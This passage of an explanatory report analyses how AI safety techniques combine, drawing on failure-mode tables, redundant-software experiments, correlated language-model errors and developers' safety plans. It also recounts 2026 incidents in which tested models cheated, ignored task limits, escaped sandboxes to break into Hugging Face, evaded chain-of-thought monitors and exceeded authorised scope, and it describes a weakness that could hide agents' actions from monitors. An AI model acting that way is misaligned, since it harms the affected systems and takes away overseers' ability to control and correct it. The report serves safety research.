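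The next table shows how often this problem could arise. It leaves out the safety tax, treats "unclear" as "yes", and assumes that a technique fails whenever one of its failure modes is present. The other six conditions form 15 pairs, and a set of techniques covers a pair only if at least one technique in the set withstands both.

| Techniques in use | Single conditions covered, out of 6 | Pairs of conditions covered, out of 15 |
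|---|---|---|
| RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation | 1 | 0 |
| Representation engineering | 4 | 6 |
| Representation engineering and debate | 5 | 6 |
| Representation engineering and Scientist AI | 6 | 11 |
| All seven | 6 | 13 |

Adding debate to representation engineering covers early deception but no additional pairs of conditions. If all six conditions arose together, only a technique that withstood them all would work, so safety would again depend on finding one extremely dependable technique.

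These assumptions are more pessimistic than Dung and Mai's definition of a failure mode, which requires only a non-negligible chance of failure. A real portfolio might therefore have some protection where the table shows none.

### Why the cheap techniques fail together

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share almost all their failure modes because they all build on the usual way of making AI models. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of data, which gives it most of its abilities, and then train it to behave well. Before the second stage begins, the model may already have learned to deceive or acquired the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment. All three techniques also rely on feedback, so they are weaker where good work is hard to recognise.

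These techniques also have a low safety tax because they build on the usual method, and RLHF even makes models more useful. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of the same failure modes by changing how a system acquires its abilities, but this change also gives them a high safety tax. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task.

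Debate is harder to classify because it needs several rounds of argument and a human judge. Its resource demands might become manageable if AI evaluators could replace most human judgments, or if a small amount of debate training were enough. Representation engineering is the main exception to the pattern, since it takes few resources and has only two failure modes. But developers apply it after a model has gained its abilities, so it is still vulnerable to early deception.

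The safety tax differs from the other six conditions because it stops developers from using a technique at all. Adding a technique with a low tax doesn't reduce the tax on another, and using both imposes a higher tax than using either alone. Dung and Mai give the example of a proposal to build only AI systems no more capable than those of 2010. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but too many developers would want to build more capable ones.

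Competition between developers can therefore remove Scientist AI and iterated amplification at the same time. Even if competing developers can still use debate, the remaining five techniques cover only five single conditions and six pairs, the same as debate and representation engineering alone, and none of the five techniques withstands dangerous generalisation.

Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue the two expensive techniques, since such projects face less commercial pressure. Of the two, they prefer Scientist AI because it doesn't depend on people labelling data and has no obvious limit on performance. They also want political action to make developers more willing and able to pay safety taxes. If successful, this could help by making several techniques usable at once, even if none of them improved. They recommend that AI companies research how to fit debate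 into ordinary training, and they consider dangerous generalisation an especially urgent problem because six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to it.

### How far to trust the analysis

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. The entries in their table are the judgments of two people, and a "yes" doesn't show how likely a technique is to fail. Two techniques with the same failure mode may not fail in the same cases. Dangerous generalisation could ruin RLHF in one situation and weak-to-strong generalisation in another, so counting shared failure modes can overstate the danger.

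The table can also understate how much techniques fail together, since it doesn't list every shared cause. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes 71% of the association between failures of several defences to how hard it was to get each harmful behaviour from the undefended model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models get more capable, which is a particular concern for techniques that use one AI system to check another.

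Dung and Mai's text also contradicts their table in several places, in both the preprint and the conference version. In the table, early deception and collusion are not failure modes of iterated amplification, but in the text they write that the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Counting these two would give iterated amplification four failure modes instead of two, and all seven techniques together would cover 11 pairs of conditions instead of 13. For Scientist AI, the table lists capability as "unclear", but in the text they count it as a failure mode, because a very capable system might manipulate people or develop goals even if its designers gave it none.

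The contradiction about representation engineering matters most for choosing what to fund. The table and the detailed discussion both list dangerous generalisation among its failure modes, but according to the closing discussion it is vulnerable only to early deception. If the closing discussion is right, representation engineering needs only one partner that withstands deception, and the table suggests that debate, Scientist AI or iterated amplification would do. In that case, if representation engineering is ready and debate will be ready before Scientist AI, a small speed-up of Scientist AI doesn't make safety arrive any sooner. If dangerous generalisation does defeat representation engineering, every month saved on Scientist AI brings safety forward. The reasons given in the detailed discussion make this less optimistic reading more convincing, but the choice between two large research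 programmes shouldn't depend on one entry in an exploratory table.

The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which Dung and Mai consider promising because they work very differently from the techniques in the table. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that limited permissions and effective supervision may contain a misaligned system, so all seven techniques could fail without causing a catastrophe. But it points out that people can also misuse a system that follows its instructions accurately. A full analysis would therefore need to include these conditions as well as more techniques.

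*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on a user's behalf, puts more weight on the weakest-link structure. It describes safeguards at different stages of a system's operation as "complementary, not substitutable". For example, if an attacker has corrupted the information a system receives, checks on its actions can't fully repair the damage. The survey concludes that developers need safeguards at most or all stages, although those at each stage can partly cover gaps in the others.

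Choosing techniques from the table is also easier than combining them. Dung and Mai think RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering are largely compatible. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system gains its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Scientist AI needs a new design and training method, so nobody yet knows whether it can be combined with representation engineering. Techniques that can't work together may still be useful as reserves. If systems began to resist shutdown, for instance, developers could switch to a training method that makes resistance less likely, provided someone had already developed one.

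A technique can also remove one failure mode while making another more important. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies MONA, a training method meant to stop AI systems from gaming their rewards through multi-step plans. MONA relies on an overseer's approval, so it works only if the overseer's judgment is good. Speeding up research on MONA alone may therefore help little until oversight is good enough.

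A more basic objection is that a capable AI system could look for a way past every safeguard at once, so failures that would be independent in an accident might not be in an attack. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post in favour of combining many techniques, accepts that a powerful misaligned system might break them all together, but argues that the system wouldn't know exactly which defences it faced. This is a reason to keep some details of the safeguards secret, though a system that has learned from published safety research could still guess many of them. Adding another safeguard against such a system helps little if the same attack defeats it along with the others.

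## Experiments on whether redundant systems fail independently

Dung and Mai had to judge from each technique's design whether it would fail when the others did. For computer programs and language models, researchers can instead run many versions on the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. The idea comes from hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports a NASA-led experiment, notes that hardware parts that wear out fail independently, so spare parts can make a machine much more reliable. But programs fail because of design mistakes, not wear, and different people may make the same mistake.

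*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

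The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. In fact this happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

The published counts also show what someone who picked programs at random could expect.

| Programs picked | Inputs per million on which all of them fail | The same figure if failures were independent |
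|---|---|---|
| One | 702 | 702 |
| Two | 13 | 0.36 |
| Three | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

Two programs failed together 54 times less often than a single program failed, and three failed together about 12 times less often than two, so redundancy was worthwhile. But multiplying the failure rates, as if the programs failed independently, would understate the chance of joint failure by a factor of 36 for two programs and about 7,000 for three. The third program still helped because no input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, whereas in the beta-factor model a common cause disables every program at once.

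About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Other students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than an unclear specification. Each common fault they examined affected programs from both universities.

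### The dispute over the result

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. In their own experiment, teams had written six versions, each in a different programming language, and the 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed independently. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and a vote goes wrong when several do. They also argued that the UCLA specification described the algorithms in so much detail that it left little room for different designs. The NASA-led experiment, whose team included one of Knight and Leveson's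 critics, tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

Knight and Leveson made the stronger case about independence, but their experiment was small. The programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. They limited their conclusion to the one application they tested, and they never claimed that voting was useless. In their experiment, a majority vote of three programs lowered the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. In the NASA-led experiment, voting lowered it from 0.006 to 0.0002.

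Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. American aviation rules allow critical systems at most one failure per billion hours. One system would have to run for more than 100,000 years to reach a billion hours, so a larger experiment can't easily solve the problem.

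### Why separate work produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee offered an explanation in 1985: some inputs are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies their model to an AI system that writes code and another that checks it. Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that two systems fail on a particular input x. Suppose that on any given input, one system's failure makes the other's no more likely. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is still:

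P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(a, b)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

For example, suppose a tenth of all inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on half of the hard inputs and on no others. Each program then fails 5% of the time, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together 0.25% of the time. But the chance that both fail on a hard input is 25%, so they fail together on 2.5% of all inputs, ten times the predicted rate, even though neither programmer copied from the other.

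Littlewood and Miller added that people who use deliberately different methods may find different inputs hard. In the table, each program has a failure rate of 5%, and only the inputs that are hard for the second program vary.

| Inputs that are hard for the second program | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| The same tenth as for the first | 2.5% |
| A tenth chosen at random | 0.25% |
| A tenth that doesn't overlap with the first | 0 |

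In the bottom row, the programs do better than independent ones would. The result shows that this is possible, but to benefit from it, a developer has to find methods that actually have difficulty with different cases.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Developers use language models to grade and monitor other language models, which is safer if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same answer on questions both got wrong.

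| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

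Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A wrong answer can be close to the right one, and good models may pick it for that reason. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. These look like Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs, although the answer key could be wrong for some of them.

The figures from Kim and colleagues show how often two models that are both wrong would reveal the mistake by disagreeing. They don't show how often both models are wrong. Disagreement is useful if there is a safe way to respond to it. Knight and Leveson describe a control system on the Airbus A310 that disconnects when its two programs differ too much, because the crew can still land safely without it. An AI developer could likewise pause a system when two monitors disagree. But if each monitor can only output "safe" or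 "unsafe", two monitors that are both wrong always agree, so comparing them can't reveal their joint mistakes.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Answering these questions would be a best-shot problem if people could recognise a right answer when any model gave it. Since they can't, they need either a majority to be right or a way to tell which model to trust.

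The trend with capability is more worrying for AI oversight than the average level of agreement. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they are independent, so simple agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure:

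κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher values mean they share more mistakes. The measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. All these models are from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may differ.

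Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect and explain that it can arise when a judge marks a wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same answer.

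Goel and colleagues also found that in weak-to-strong generalisation, the stronger model improved more on tasks where it was less similar to its supervisor. They note that this is a correlation and does not establish cause, and that multiple-choice questions test only a narrow part of what models do.

### Programs written by language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

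Much of the overlap came from one mistake: many programs used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, as specified, which can be smaller. Changing the programming language did little to prevent this. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, while the others failed on an average of about 416 inputs each. Voting protected against the worst program, which failed 10,469 times alone, but not against a mistake that two members shared. Ron and colleagues tested only one specification and kept one program from each combination of system, model and language, so another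 run could give different counts.

A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), measures how much voting still helps when programs may fail together. The researchers had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems in five languages, with three kinds of prompt, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. On average, a remaining program had an 88% chance of passing every other test for its problem. A majority vote of three programs raised this reliability to 90%, and a vote of five raised it to 91%.

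The next table gives the actual gain from voting as a share of the gain that independent failures would have produced. Across all votes of five, the share was 0.44, which implies that independent programs would have reached a reliability of about 0.95.

| Programs in the vote | Share of the gain, three programs | Share of the gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
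| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From the same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped much more than changing the prompt. In votes of five, the pair of models whose failures overlapped least captured 0.69 of the possible gain, so choosing models carefully can be better than adding more of them. But no combination beat the best single model, which had a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the strongest pair.

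This last result applies to voting, where weak members can outvote a strong one. Monitors can instead be set up so that an alarm from any one of them stops an action. Adding a weak monitor then can't increase the number of dangerous actions that get through, though it may cause more false alarms.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic mistake of relying on overall features of a grid, such as its dimensions, and ignoring how its values were arranged. Programs that seem to fail for different reasons on one set of tests can therefore share a weakness that another set would expose.

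The study's estimate of the gain under independence assumes that all tests of a given program are equally hard. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from tests that are hard for any programmer, human or AI, rather than from anything the models have in common. Joint failures on those tests are just as harmful, so voting still helps less than the estimate, but they limit how much a developer could gain by choosing more varied models. The study also left out the largest frontier systems, and contest problems are smaller and clearer than most real software.

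### From copies of one safeguard to different techniques

All these experiments compare several attempts at the same task. They apply directly to using one language model to check another, where the checker may share the blind spots of the model it checks. They apply only by analogy to a combination such as interpretability and a new training method. A tool that inspects a model's internals may fail on different cases than a monitor that reads its output, which would be an example of Littlewood and Miller's deliberate diversity. But methods that look different may still fail on the same cases.

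Goel and colleagues caution that techniques proposed as complements may overlap. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but later work found that the two had similar effects on how models behave. Overlap can help when techniques share side effects. If two techniques make a model refuse the same harmless questions, using both adds less to the safety tax than if each worsened different answers.

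*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a way to measure how much a system's failures overlap with its checker's. Researchers plant flaws that the system didn't produce, then divide the checker's miss rate on the system's own flaws by its miss rate on the planted ones. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. If the checker misses 30% of the system's own flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. If that system makes a flaw in 1% of its outputs, tests with planted flaws alone would suggest that 0.1% of outputs contain a flaw the checker misses, when the true figure is 0.3%.

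The paper argues that conventional software tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, because they don't learn from the same data as the models. But they still depend on the specification being correct.

Overestimating independence can also lead a funder to speed up the wrong technique. Suppose a developer will release a system once the chance that its safeguards all miss a dangerous action is below 0.1%. It has one monitor that misses 2% of such actions and will have a second with the same miss rate in 2028. Multiplying the rates gives 0.04%, so the second monitor seems to be enough. But if shared blind spots make joint misses ten times as likely, the true figure is 0.4%, and the developer has to wait for a technique that fails in different cases. If that technique is due in 2030, finishing it six months early would allow an earlier safe release,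 but speeding up the second monitor would not.

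## How developers' plans and decisions combine techniques

AI developers have to decide which safeguards a system needs before they train or release it. Their published plans describe how the safeguards should work together, and their decisions to halt or go ahead suggest which ones they are willing to do without.

### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan focuses on misuse by people and on misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.

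Developers have two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model. To do this, they have to get better at overseeing the model's work, use that oversight to train it, and work out which situations need oversight for good behaviour to carry over to new ones. The second is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, using monitoring and access limits to prevent severe harm even if the training has failed.

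The two lines are alternatives, because either could prevent the harm, but the training line needs all three of its steps. If those steps arrive on dates O, G and R, and the monitoring and access controls on date C, protection against misalignment arrives at:

T = min(max(O, G, R), C)

Suppose the three training steps arrive in 2027, 2028 and 2031, and the controls in 2029. Protection then arrives in 2029, and speeding up the last training step helps only if it saves more than two years.

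The plan for misuse has a different structure. Someone who wants a model's dangerous abilities can steal the model or try to get them through ordinary use, so Google DeepMind has to block both routes. On the second route, several safeguards back each other up, including training the model to refuse, monitoring users, and giving access only to people the company has vetted. Shah and colleagues also suggest using AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by quickly repairing flaws in critical infrastructure. If this worked well enough, it could make up for a failure on either route.

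The two defences against misalignment, training and monitoring, aren't fully separate. Shah and colleagues expect both to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so a weakness in AI overseers could affect both. They also say developers may want to avoid training on a monitor's verdicts, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. If that happened, the training would make monitoring less effective.

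Shah and colleagues mainly choose methods that developers can quickly add to existing ways of building models, partly because they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They doubt that some other approaches, which might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, will be ready in time. Choosing the quicker methods makes sense only if they can replace those approaches.

The plan makes four background assumptions. The first three are that AI may become more capable than people, that it may become very powerful by 2030, and that progress may accelerate as AI automates research. The plan prepares for these possibilities but doesn't depend on them. It does depend on the fourth, that general capabilities won't jump suddenly when inputs such as computing power grow gradually. Developers could then test their safeguards on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next. A large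 jump could defeat both lines of defence at once.

### Eight conditions for one plan

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026) calls this the best plan its author knew of from a leading AI company, but criticises it for depending on too many things at once. The post lists eight conditions and argues that the plan fails if any one is false.

| Part of the plan | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Working out how to handle more capable systems when they appear | Capabilities improve without unexpectedly large jumps. There is enough time to develop safeguards. |
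| Adding stricter measures when a system becomes dangerous | Someone can tell which level of capability is dangerous. Tests reveal dangerous capabilities where they exist. |
| Using AI to help solve alignment | The AI helper is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned. Google devotes enough computing power to alignment research. An AI capable enough to help isn't itself an existential threat. AI short of superintelligence can solve the problem. |

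If the eight conditions are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. But several are probably correlated. If capabilities improve gradually, developers are more likely to have time to respond. Good tests of what a system can do should also help people judge when it has become dangerous. If alignment is a fairly easy problem, a less capable AI could solve it, and that AI would be less of a threat. If the two conditions in each of these three pairs were always true or false together, the eight conditions would amount to five, and the chance would rise to 59%. Without any information about how the conditions are related, the chance that all eight are true could be from 20% to 90%.

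The number of conditions is also debatable. Four of the eight concern using AI to solve alignment, which the post treats as a requirement of the plan. Shah and colleagues say only that AI may take on more safety work, and that their approach isn't primarily aimed at building a system to do it. If the plan can succeed without those four conditions, the estimate that treats conditions as independent rises to 66%. But the post says its list is incomplete, and further conditions would lower the estimate.

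Shah and colleagues could also reply that repeated testing would show them which assumptions were wrong, so they could change the plan before it failed. This reply is reasonable for most of the conditions, but not for the one about sudden jumps, because a large enough jump would leave no time to change the plan.

The post calls this kind of plan "depth-first" and recommends "breadth-first" plans, whose parts depend on different conditions. For example, if one measure depends on condition A, another on B and a third on C, the plan still works even if two of the conditions are false. The post credits Google with some breadth for its two lines of defence, but argues for alternatives within each line as well. It also says companies should publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails.

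Lines of defence that depend on the same conditions all fail if one of those conditions is false, so adding more of them helps little. Suppose there is a 43% chance that all eight conditions are true, and that each of the two lines then works 90% of the time, independently of the other. The chance of success is 42.6%. A third, equally reliable line would raise it only to 43.0%, but making one of the eight conditions certain would raise it to 47.4%. A funder who accepted these figures would do better to find a way around one of the shared conditions than to speed up another safeguard that depends on all of them.

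### Which safeguards failed together in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models inside sandboxes (isolated computer environments). The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened to each safeguard.

| Safeguard | During the July tests | What OpenAI found afterwards |
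|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The models cheated and ignored limits on their tasks. | Training had rewarded similar cheating. |
| Controls used in released products | Not in use | ChatGPT's standard setup and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. |
| Monitors that read the models' reasoning | Not running on these tests | They would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. |
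| Sandbox | In use, but the models escaped. | It contained previously unknown flaws. |
| Staff response to warnings | Staff had seen early signs in May, but the leaders handling a related incident in early July didn't understand their significance. | Some of the early signs should have led to action sooner. |

The models got past the sandbox, but they didn't have to get past the monitors or the product controls because OpenAI hadn't switched those on. The common cause was partly a decision about coverage, since OpenAI had not extended all the protections on its released products to its internal tests. Dung and Mai's table of failure modes doesn't cover this kind of shared failure, because they assume that developers use the techniques they have. Extending an existing monitor to more of OpenAI's work might have helped more than inventing a new one.

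OpenAI's later tests suggest that one more working safeguard might have been enough to stop the models from breaking into Hugging Face. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

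The replay favours monitoring in two ways. First, OpenAI already knew what had happened, and its investigators had used that knowledge to improve their monitoring for this kind of behaviour. Second, an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had not followed up the signs they saw in May. Monitoring therefore has its own weakest-link structure, because it needs both detection and a response.

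METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the models' behaviour with help from the research group Redwood Research. According to METR's report, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They had too much material to read unaided, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's own models. Readers discussing the report online pointed out that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a minor part in the incident.

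Readers also quoted METR's account of a model that reviewed one of the transcripts and didn't make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. A second model, asked to check the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no specific evidence that either model had deliberately played down the behaviour, but the case shows that an AI reviewer can add less protection than it seems to, even without colluding with the system under review.

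### Halting when one safeguard fails

A month after the incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named monitoring, alignment and security as "three reinforcing safeguards". For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened and tested its research environments and extended its monitoring to more of its work. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, a substantial safety tax.

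OpenAI was improving several safeguards at once, so the two-week pause reveals little about which ones it considered necessary. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. This suggests it didn't think better containment and monitoring were enough. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted on the blog thezvi, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the slowdown to "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had restarted the run on 28 August.

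That summer, Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). By pausing only the riskier training environments, Anthropic implied that its existing safeguards were good enough for the others.

A second incident at OpenAI came closer to testing one safeguard at a time. On 20 September, a model in training used a network configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Containment had failed, but the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported.

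OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, even though monitoring had just caught the problem. If it had considered monitoring enough, it could have stopped only the affected run and corrected the error. OpenAI seems to have treated containment as a necessary part of training.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet, but that it found no route they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". So in these tests, containment could fail while monitoring still worked. The word "trivially" leaves open whether a more determined system could have defeated both.

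OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after repairing the flaws, cutting off internet access and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. IT之家 reports that one new control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Later that month, METR and Redwood Research gave a reason not to rely on monitoring alone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that their review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

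### Three parts of a safety case

On 29 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes their three parts as alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI wants to build towards a safety case for such training, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

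The guidelines call for work on all three parts, which suggests a weakest-link structure, but a developer could also argue in a safety case that very strong containment makes up for uncertain alignment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they were a goal rather than a fixed test for every training run. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not later use of a model inside or outside the company.

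One of the recommendations is to keep a model's step-by-step reasoning out of the input to the automated graders that reward or penalise it, which protects monitoring from alignment training. Shah and colleagues are wary of using a monitor's verdicts in training for the same reason. A developer who speeds up alignment training without this precaution could lose some of the protection that monitoring provides.

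By November, OpenAI was describing a more flexible arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company uses four layers of protection to depend less on any one, and its reviewers judge whether the combination is enough for a given model and its access. During training, when alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. As a model gains wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important.

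The way techniques combine can change over a model's lifetime. A sandbox can make up for poor alignment while the model is cut off from the internet, but not once the model is working online for customers. Better sandboxes may therefore allow training to go ahead sooner without making the model safe to release any sooner.

### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September even though one of its safeguards had weakened. Monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes do so during sabotage tasks.

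OpenAI considered Astra better aligned than Sol and called alignment its primary means of preventing misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. It also extended monitoring to every external use of Astra that involved tools. The release suggests that OpenAI was willing to accept less effective monitoring for better alignment, as long as it kept some of both. This fits the formulas between the minimum and the maximum better than the pure weakest-link rule.

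The trade is harder to judge if the evidence for better alignment depends on monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If the flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, some of this drop could reflect weaker detection. For example, if Sol misbehaved in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and the monitor caught 90% of these cases, it would raise 9 flags. If it caught only 60% of Astra's cases, 4.5 flags would correspond to 7.5 cases, so misbehaviour would have fallen by only a quarter while flags halved. Tests that don't use the chain of thought would help to show how much misbehaviour had fallen, and OpenAI concludes that the field needs more ways of auditing alignment.

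OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the planned October release of the model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI still cited it as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The two decisions suggest that OpenAI will release a model that has become harder to monitor, but not one whose alignment falls short.

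### Other reasons to require every safeguard

A company may halt when one safeguard fails even if its safeguards are substitutes, meaning that any one of them would usually be enough. Suppose a model attempts something that would cause a loss of 1,000 units if it succeeded. Containment and monitoring each fail to stop it 2% of the time, independently, so both fail only 0.04% of the time. If containment is out of action, the expected loss from continuing is 20 units. If pausing to repair it causes a loss of 11 units, the total expected loss from pausing is 11.4 units, including the 0.4 that remains once both safeguards work, so the company should pause. If the model's success would cause a loss of only 100 units, the expected loss from continuing would be 2 units, and the company should carry on.

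OpenAI's own rules may also have required some of its caution. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, regardless of release plans. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach this level in cybersecurity. In its account of the summer pause, OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop work on systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard, but that promise doesn't commit it to any particular set of techniques.

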